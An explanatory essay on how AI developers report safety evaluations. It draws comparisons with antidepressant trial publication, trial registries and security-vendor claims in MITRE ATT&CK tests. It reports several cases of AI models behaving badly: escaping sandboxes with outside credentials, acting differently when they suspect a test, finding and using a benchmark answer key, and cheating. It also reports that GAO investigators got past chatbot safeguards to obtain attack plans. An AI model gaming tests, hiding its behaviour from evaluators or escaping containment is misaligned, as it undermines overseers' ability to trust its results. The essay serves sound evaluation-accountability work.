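Two hypothetical models each give harmful help in response to 1% of dangerous requests with safeguards on. With safeguards off, the first does so 2% of the time and the second 90%. Their developers could publish the same 1%, but the first model's safeguards prevent only one harmful answer in every 100 dangerous requests, while the second's prevent 89. If someone steals the models or finds a reliable way around the safeguards, the second is 45 times as likely to give harmful help. Safeguards can also be off by mistake, as Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used.

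Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), from the safety research group FAR.AI, argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should therefore publish both results. They found that most companies at the time reported only one, but credited OpenAI with reporting both for its o1 model.

They then tried the idea on four models that are now obsolete. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger its safeguards, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

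| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous from the first column alone. The second column alone makes o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more chemistry and would have been more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards. The exercise was a demonstration, and the researchers call the cut-offs they used to classify the models arbitrary. They couldn't get the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge of chemistry as a stand-in for the ability to help make a weapon.

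Anthropic now comes closer to what they asked for, because it releases one model in two forms. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the public form. A reader needs both statements to see that the underlying model could do serious harm and that the public depends on the safeguards to prevent it. Mythos 5.1 still has some safeguards, though, so its results may understate what the model could do with none.

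The right figure also depends on which model the reader will use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November launch post, invites organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. For an organisation that gets access, the Mythos results are the relevant ones, because Fable's extra protection won't apply.

Safeguards can make a model less useful as well as safer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its hacking safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A company that advertised Mythos's ability score beside Fable's safety score would be describing a product nobody can buy. Anthropic avoided this by putting both models in one table and explaining the gap in a footnote.

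Running a test both with and without a filter can also reveal a problem with the test itself that one result alone might hide. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. A filter can only block attacks, so PromptGuard is very unlikely to have made the model easier to fool. The rate with the filter was probably higher because contestants who had found a working attack kept submitting new versions to win a prize for the shortest, and each success raised the rate.

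### The version that people use

A product may contain more than one model, which can affect both its capability and its safety. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after an export ban, users complained that it had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found that the model was unchanged but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. In the attack tests in the Fable 5.1 card, paddo writes, every successful attack ran on the fallback model that takes over when the safeguards intervene. Testing only the main model would have missed all of these attacks.

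A model may also change after testing. GPT-5 behaved very differently in October 2025 than in August, under the same name, and Google's outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro than the one Google released. A useful report gives the exact version and date, the instructions and filters used with the model, and any other model that might answer in its place. If the developer changed something after the test, it should say what changed and rerun at least part of the test.

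### When the model suspects a test

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

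The model may have recognised that it was being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic also found that the model mentioned this possibility more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

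The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, so they don't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it suspected a test. Considering a possibility is also weaker than believing it. But some arithmetic shows why the 96% matters. Suppose the model had the same suspicion in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. Then:

overall rate = 0.96 × rate when suspicious + 0.04 × rate when not suspicious

If a model was suspicious in 96% of test runs, an overall rule-breaking rate of 3.1% could come from a model that breaks the rules 3.1% of the time whether or not it is suspicious. It could equally come from a model that never breaks them when suspicious and breaks them 77.5% of the time when it isn't. Real use might be much more like the 4% of runs in which the model wasn't suspicious.

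A different measure of awareness gives a much lower rate. Anthropic's figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, which cheema discusses, comes from tools that read the model's internal activity, and it counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. If that share also applied to the sandbox test, and every violation happened in the other 57% of scenarios, the rate in those scenarios would be 3.1 / 0.57, or 5.4%. The same 3.1% could therefore correspond to a rate of at most 5.4% or as much as 77.5%, depending on which kind of awareness changes behaviour and how reliably the tools detect it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

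cheema complains that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested but gave almost no estimate of how awareness changed its behaviour, or even in which direction. The share on Anthropic's measure was higher than for Opus 5.5 (36%), Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Opus 5 (32%), so the omission matters more than it did for earlier models.

Other evidence suggests that awareness usually makes models look safer. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Similarly, peralice found that one line about a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. But awareness could sometimes make models look less safe, because a model that thinks nothing real is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

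Counting how often a model mentions being tested is not enough to measure how often it recognizes a test. According to IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions. A developer that counted only these statements would have concluded that awareness had fallen from one model to the next, when it had risen.

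Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose a way to work out which safety claims survive this problem. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions that resemble ordinary use:

differential = rate in tests − rate in use

In one example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims it will scheme in no more than 10% of real use. If other evidence puts the differential between testing and use at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20), or 25%, and the claim is false even though the model passed the test comfortably.

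They also prove that an average over a mixture of conditions cannot show how much a model's behavior differs between them, however many runs it includes. If two settings are tested equally often, a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. To show the difference, testers have to vary the conditions and publish the results for each one separately.

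If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often the model does it is weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below a limit can be wrong altogether, especially for behaviour such as deception that a model could suppress while being watched. In practice, the second set of conditions is hard to build. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no realistic equivalent, and that testers would then have to leave the differential undetermined.

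Some evidence shows how unrealistic current tests are. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic looked for internal signs that a model recognised a test. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. By that measure, even ordinary-looking coding problems seemed much more like tests than real conversations did.

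Recognising a test can also raise a score. Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

AISI expects oversight to get harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

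### Testing the product in secret

Evaluators can test the version that people use by working through an ordinary account without telling the developer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced feasible attack plans, two meant to kill many people and two targeting the electrical grid, according to the GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, which it released to the public in November.

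At first, the safeguards on every platform reacted to the investigators' requests, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. But the investigators got round them with common techniques and had a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. The investigators checked that the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. A developer that counted refusals could have recorded many successes during those hours and still have failed to prevent its platform from producing a viable plan.

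GAO notes that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The tests show that these safeguards could fail, but they don't give a failure rate or a basis for ranking the four products. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO chose the platforms based on usage statistics and randomly assigned each one to a single scenario. It labelled them A to D in its table of results, so readers can't tell which company's product produced which plan.

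## Finding the results that were left out

A developer that publishes only its favourable results can mislead readers even if every result is true. Two calculations show how large the effect can be.

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on an old model and a new one that behave identically. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds a significant difference is:

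1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

On average, half of these false alarms make the new model look worse. The chance of at least one apparent improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each difference would have to meet a 0.25% threshold, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But readers can make this correction only if they know how many tests there were.

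In the second calculation, a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each score differs from the true value by random noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the true value.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain from reporting the best, in standard deviations of the noise |
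|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If all ten versions truly fail on 5% of dangerous requests, and the developer tests each on a different 1,000 requests, their measured failure rates will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The lowest of the ten will be about 4% on average, so the developer could announce a fifth fewer failures than the old model's 5% without having improved anything. The apparent gain would be smaller if every version got the same 1,000 requests, because an easy or hard set would affect them all in the same direction. The developer can remove the inflation by testing the chosen version again on new requests and publishing the second result.

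### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking members of the public which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It measures popularity rather than safety, but a dispute about it shows how developers can select which results to report.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers privately tested many versions before release, while the leaderboard published scores only for the versions they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. They couldn't see the final scores of those versions, so the paper doesn't show how much Meta gained or whether it released its top scorer.

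Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They submitted two copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that they had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. They also correctly noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can pick its best score benefits from that noise.

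The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much the researchers assume the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

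The table above helps reconcile these numbers. If the 50 versions were equally good, a gain of 11 points would imply noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about 21 points. So the gain from picking the top scorer depends largely on how many votes each version has received when the developer chooses.

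LMArena argues that developers should use the leaderboard to find their best model, and that only a better model can produce a large gain. This is reasonable when the versions differ, but part of the winner's lead will still be luck, and the developer may announce the score before enough new votes arrive to correct it. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response skipped this problem. He thought the arrangement encouraged developers to game the system, and that people could have learned from the hidden scores how well each company's models usually do.

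Singh and colleagues want the LMArena leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. LMArena made the weaker promise that, if a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. A developer that tests ten models gets no label, although choosing the best of ten gives roughly two thirds of the gain from choosing the best of 50.

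### Antidepressant trials that never appeared

Medicine has better evidence about missing results, because for some drugs a regulator holds all the trial results. A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must register the relevant trials with the agency, state in advance how it will measure success, and later submit the results. Doctors mostly read journals, which publish only some of these results.

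Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, against the results published in journals. They searched for an article matching each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
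|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 were positive, or 51%. The missing results also inflated the drugs' average advantage over placebo by about a third, from 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data to 0.41 in the journals. The drugs still beat placebo overall. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the negative trials or the journals had rejected them.

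Some of the missing trials had appeared in print, but in a form that hid their results. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the 74 trials and found 32 without an article of their own. Nine of these had not been published anywhere, and the other 23 had appeared only in papers that combined several trials. Two trials of the antidepressant duloxetine appeared in 44 and 36 such papers, respectively. Only 5% of the papers that combined trials reached negative conclusions, all of them about safety rather than whether the drug worked.

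An average across safety tests can hide a bad result in the same way. If a model's score falls 15 points on a self-harm test and rises four points on each of nine other tests, its average rises about two points. A reader who sees only the average will think the model has become safer in every area.

### Choosing the outcome afterwards

The table includes 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive but that journals presented as positive. These are examples of outcome switching, which means reporting a different measure from the one planned, usually because it looks better. Nine of the articles left out the result for the planned main outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to a favorable result.

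A long trial may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes, so researchers who can choose the main one at the end will often find one that improved. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for signs of this in 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment significantly improved the main outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only two of the 25 published from 2000 onward (8%). None of the earlier trials had been publicly registered before publication, but all of the later ones had.

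Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if researchers had still been free to choose which outcome to report, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations for the fall. The later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Better routine care might, because it leaves a new treatment less room to help, and so might the institute's greater involvement in running the trials. They say they can't show that registration caused the change.

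Their own table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, which is another reason for caution. Registration could have committed those researchers to an outcome before they knew the results, but not before they designed the trial. Very large trials also tend not to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports a significant benefit on the main outcome in only 33 of 120.

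Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested outcome switching more directly in *COMPare*. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, looking in each article for the outcomes that the researchers had specified before the trial began. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

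The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

Some of the editors' replies resembled those companies give when asked for missing results. Two journals said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although they had printed unplanned ones. *The New England Journal of Medicine* added that any reader could compare the article with the original plan. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

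The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better point, that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that planning ahead "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes learn during a trial that they chose a poor measure. But the reporting rules that COMPare applied allow changes if the researchers disclose them, and the articles disclosed only 14% of the new outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues disclosed the two outcomes they had added to their own study after planning it.

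COMPare counted every discrepancy, however minor, and didn't judge whether it changed a trial's conclusion. *The New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported 96% of main outcomes, so some of the 58 letters probably concerned details that few doctors would care about.

### Registries, deadlines and a checklist

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers record what they will test, on whom, and how they will judge the result. Each entry has a date, and ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions, so a reader can see what changed and when. An entry also makes the trial's existence public, so it is harder for the sponsor to hide the trial.

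Medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require registration before a trial began, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Sponsors must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of the half a million studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside these rules. The exempt studies include early-stage drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

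Many sponsors miss the deadline. In April 2026 the FDA announced that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. By its count, 29.6% of the trials the law probably covers lacked those results. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency hadn't disclosed which years it had examined. Citeline, which reports on the drug industry, thought the count included some trials with valid reasons for delay and others whose results were still in quality review. The share of trials in violation may therefore be lower.

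The FDA has also sent formal notices to individual companies, including Duchesnay and Addex in October, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*. Enforcement had been weak for years. By 2022, the government had collected none of the more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law.

Even so, reporting has improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, and by almost nothing when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The researchers credit the new rules with a major role, but four drugs is a small sample, and they add that lawsuits and bad publicity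 might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

Registries deal with what researchers planned. A checklist called CONSORT covers what they should include in the final article. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, which has 30 items. Several of them make selection easier to detect:

- The article must give the registration number and date, and say where readers can find the full plan.
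- It must define each planned outcome precisely, including the measurement, how the researchers combined the data and when they took it.
- It must disclose important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes, and give the reasons.
- It must report a result and margin of error for every main and secondary outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, it must give both the absolute and the relative effect.
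- It must separate planned analyses from those the researchers thought of later.

A diagram also accounts for everyone who entered the trial, so readers can see how many dropped out before the final count.

CONSORT doesn't tell researchers how to run a trial, and it has no enforcement power of its own. A review of 50 studies, covering 16,604 trials, found that journals endorsing CONSORT published more complete information on 25 of 27 checklist items than other journals did. This may be because better journals are more likely to endorse it. CONSORT's website listed all five journals in the COMPare study as endorsing it, though *The New England Journal of Medicine* said it had never required authors to comply.

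### Comparing one system card with the next

Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because the FDA had a list of them. A reader of a system card usually has no such list, but can use the developer's previous card as a rough substitute.

A reader can find missing results by listing every test in the older card, with its result, and looking for each one in the newer card. If a test is missing, the reader should check whether its results were getting worse when last reported and whether the developer explained the removal. If the test is still there, the reader should check that the prompts, grader, pass mark and comparison model are the same. Missing results should count as unknown, so if the older card had 20 tests and the newer one reports improvement on the 14 that remain, between 14 and 20 have improved.

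OpenAI decided to leave its Anti-Scheming and Memory tests, whose results had been getting worse, out of future cards. Google retired some hacking tests for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies disclosed the removals and gave reasons. Readers should worry most about changes they could find only by comparing the earlier card with the later one.

A developer can also keep a verdict the same while changing what it means. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. It had updated two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for helping to develop new biological or chemical weapons, so "below the threshold" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two reports. Anthropic put the list near the front, much as CONSORT asks researchers to do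 with changes to a trial. A reader who wants to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one has to compare the two definitions and apply the old one to the new results.

Two Anthropic cards published within three weeks of each other in September 2026 compare new models with different baselines. In the summary of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the results of its standard safety tests mixed compared with Mythos 5. In the Opus 5.5 summary, it calls the results broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Each comparison makes sense because each new model has an obvious predecessor, but readers can't tell from these two statements whether Opus 5.5 did better or worse than Mythos 5.1.

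The paragraphs on hacking also differ. In the first summary, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it reports, and names four of them: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. In the second, it says that Opus 5.5 matches or beats both models on all the hacking tests it reports, but names none. A reader can check whether those four tests appear in the body of the newer card, though their absence from the summary isn't evidence that Anthropic dropped any of them. The words "we report" also limit the claim to the tests that Anthropic chose to include.

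### Registering AI tests in advance

Pre-registration means publicly recording, before a test, what the testers will measure and how they will judge it. This practice is harder to copy from medicine because AI models differ from drugs in three ways.

AI safety tests are easier to repeat than clinical trials. A heart trial can take ten years and thousands of patients, so few sponsors could repeat one until they got a good result by chance. A developer can often rerun a safety test overnight. If its plan named only the test, the developer could run it 30 times and publish the best result. The plan would also have to fix the number of runs, and the developer would have to log every run it started, including those it abandoned. But being able to rerun tests quickly also makes it easy to check a suspiciously good score with new prompts.

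*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation rules affect the ranking of prediction models, illustrates the record-keeping involved. The researchers registered their rules before running the tests, kept every negative result and logged 147 changes to the plan. They also stopped four defective runs and redid them. A developer's log would probably be just as messy. If readers treated every amendment as a sign of cheating, developers would have a reason to stop publishing them.

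Second, models change quickly, so a plan written for one version may be out of date when the next arrives. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses the arrival of new models to limit p-hacking by researchers who use language models in their work. P-hacking is the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. After trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models, the researchers registered their data, settings, exclusion rules and measures on March 25, 2026. They then applied the plan to six models that had not existed on that date, so they could not have chosen the settings to suit those models.

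An AI developer could do something similar by registering the tests for its next model before training is finished. This would be a weaker safeguard than it was for outside researchers, because the developer controls the training and could prepare the model for the tests. It would still prevent the developer from choosing the tests after seeing the scores.

Third, a detailed plan can reveal test questions that a developer has good reason to keep secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, allows for this. At a minimum, a developer must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

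A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the contents but would change if anyone edited the document. An auditor who sees the plan in confidence, or anyone once it's safe to release, could then use the code to confirm that the plan hasn't changed. But a developer could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suited its results, so somebody would have to make sure that each test had only one plan.

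Several other proposals are aimed mainly at researchers. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for compulsory pre-registration in AI research and notes that the field's conferences and journals don't require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals encourage or require it, or at least ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why. It also recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the people who built an evaluation published its design beforehand, including how they would choose or exclude tasks.

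Journals and conferences can refuse to print a paper, but they can't stop a company from publishing a system card on its own website. A plan would also achieve little if nobody checked the results against it. All five journals in the COMPare study had staff responsible for checking articles before publication, yet most of the articles still didn't match their plans.

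## What happened when security vendors were tested by outsiders

A company that lets an outsider run the test no longer chooses the metric, cases or grader, but it still decides whether to take part and what to announce afterwards. The market for security software shows how much those two decisions matter.

Since 2019, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has tested products that monitor a company's computers for signs of an attack and alert its security staff. It publishes the results but does not name a winner. In December 2025, at least three of the 11 companies in the latest round announced that they had detected 100% of the attacks.

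### How MITRE runs a test

The tests are built on ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how three teams prepare them. One team studies real attackers and chooses which to imitate, a second builds the tools and carries out a whole break-in on a mock network, and a third determines what a product should detect.

Vendors volunteer for MITRE's test and know beforehand which kind of attacker to expect. MITRE's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors get a document listing the techniques in scope but aren't told which ones MITRE will use.

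Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the 2024 round, in which each vendor's test took several days. MITRE first let the attack run without interruption so that the product had a chance to detect every part of it. The vendor then had a day to change settings or add detection rules before MITRE tested the product again. Finally, MITRE ran a separate test of whether the product could block attacks.

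MITRE divides each attack into small actions called sub-steps and records what the product showed for each one. Trend Micro's *The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK* lists the grades used in an earlier round. Suppose an attacker copies passwords out of a computer's memory:

- If the product only logs the event, MITRE records "telemetry".
- If it flags the event as suspicious without saying why, that is a "general" detection.
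- If it reports an attempt to get hold of passwords, that is a "tactic" detection.
- If it names the method, credential dumping, that is a "technique" detection, the most detailed grade.

The remaining grade, "none", means that nothing the product showed met MITRE's criteria. *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* says that MITRE Engenuity gives no "scores, rankings, or ratings", so vendors calculate their own.

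### How several vendors reached 100%

In 2023 Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Microsoft all reported 100%. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) explains that CrowdStrike and Microsoft used a looser definition that counted sub-steps their products had logged without raising an alert. Users would notice those sub-steps only if they checked the logs.

The year before, SentinelOne had reported detecting 108 of 109 sub-steps, which Techzine says no other vendor did. Yet TechSpective's *Who Wins the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2022) credited Cybereason with the best results in the tests' history, with "no spin or creative manipulation". It also invited readers to a Cybereason webinar.

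The 2025 round had 90 sub-steps. MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. CrowdStrike (2025), Sophos and Cybereason each announced 100% detection, while ESET reported 66.67%, which would be 60 of the 90 sub-steps. The last two columns of the table come from Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*.

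| Company | Sub-steps detected | Alerts per attack | Blocked harmless activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 100%, after a chance to change settings | a handful | no |
| Sophos | 100%, after a chance to change settings | hundreds | yes |
| Cybereason | 100%, with no changes | a handful | yes |
| ESET | 66.67%, run not stated | a handful | no |

The two runs measure different things. In a hypothetical case, a product detects 70 of 90 sub-steps on the first run, its engineers write rules for the 20 it missed, and it detects all 90 on the second. The vendor can truthfully report 78% or 100%, but the 78% is the better guide to how the product would handle an attack its engineers hadn't prepared for. The second run has some value because, as ESET points out, security teams constantly reconfigure their products and need to be able to do so easily.

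Sophos discloses in a footnote that its 100% figure comes from the second run. CrowdStrike's *100% detection. 100% protection. Zero false positives* also discloses this in a footnote. Neither gives the first-run figure alongside. In its launch post, CrowdStrike called the result "flawless" and captioned a chart of its coverage "after all execution runs were completed". The post did not explain that vendors could change their settings between runs.

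Sophos also reports that it reached the technique grade on 86 of the 90 sub-steps, so it could have announced 96%. Readers need that figure to compare Sophos with CrowdStrike, which claims the technique grade on every sub-step.

Cybereason announced perfect scores "in detection and protection with no false positives". However, one of the blocking tests consisted entirely of harmless activity, and Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked some of it. Cybereason may have been thinking only of the detection tests, but its statement also covered protection. If Forrester is right, Cybereason's claim was untrue, not just a best-case figure.

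The "100% protection" figure is based on only five attacks. MITRE planned seven blocking tests, but it dropped one for every vendor because it couldn't reliably tell an administrator's legitimate changes from an attacker's, and it used another to check for false alarms. If the remaining five were a random sample, a product that stopped them all could still miss up to 45% of all attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level. They weren't a random sample, so that bound is only a rough guide.

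It's also doubtful that buyers should want 100% detection. Forrester notes that some of the actions MITRE tracks, such as opening a command-line window, are often innocent. ESET says it deliberately doesn't label everything, because the extra alerts would overwhelm analysts. ESET scored 66.67%, so it has an obvious reason to argue this, but CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, also told TechSpective (2025) that a product that raised alerts on everything "to game the test" would be unusable in practice.

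### From 30 participants to 11

| Year | Participants | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | average 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | average 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | two thirds of participants below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | average "almost 100 percent" |

These figures come from Techzine, although *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) gives 30 participants for 2023. The 2025 average looks too high, because ESET scored 66.67%, and the average couldn't have been above 97% even if the other ten companies had all scored 100%. MITRE also imitates different attackers each year, so the averages aren't strictly comparable.

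Still, the table shows how an industry's results can improve without any product getting better. Techzine attributes the jump in 2025 to weaker participants leaving, but some strong ones left too. Microsoft announced its withdrawal in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on September 12.

All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. Palo Alto Networks noted that it had achieved 100% technique-level detection in the previous two rounds without changing its settings, and listed good results from other testers. Microsoft had used its MITRE results in advertising as recently as December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

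MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted part of the blame, telling Infosecurity Magazine that the test takes a lot of vendors' time, that MITRE may have made it too hard that year, and that a forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, pointed to two additions to the test, alert counts in 2024 and cloud systems in 2025.

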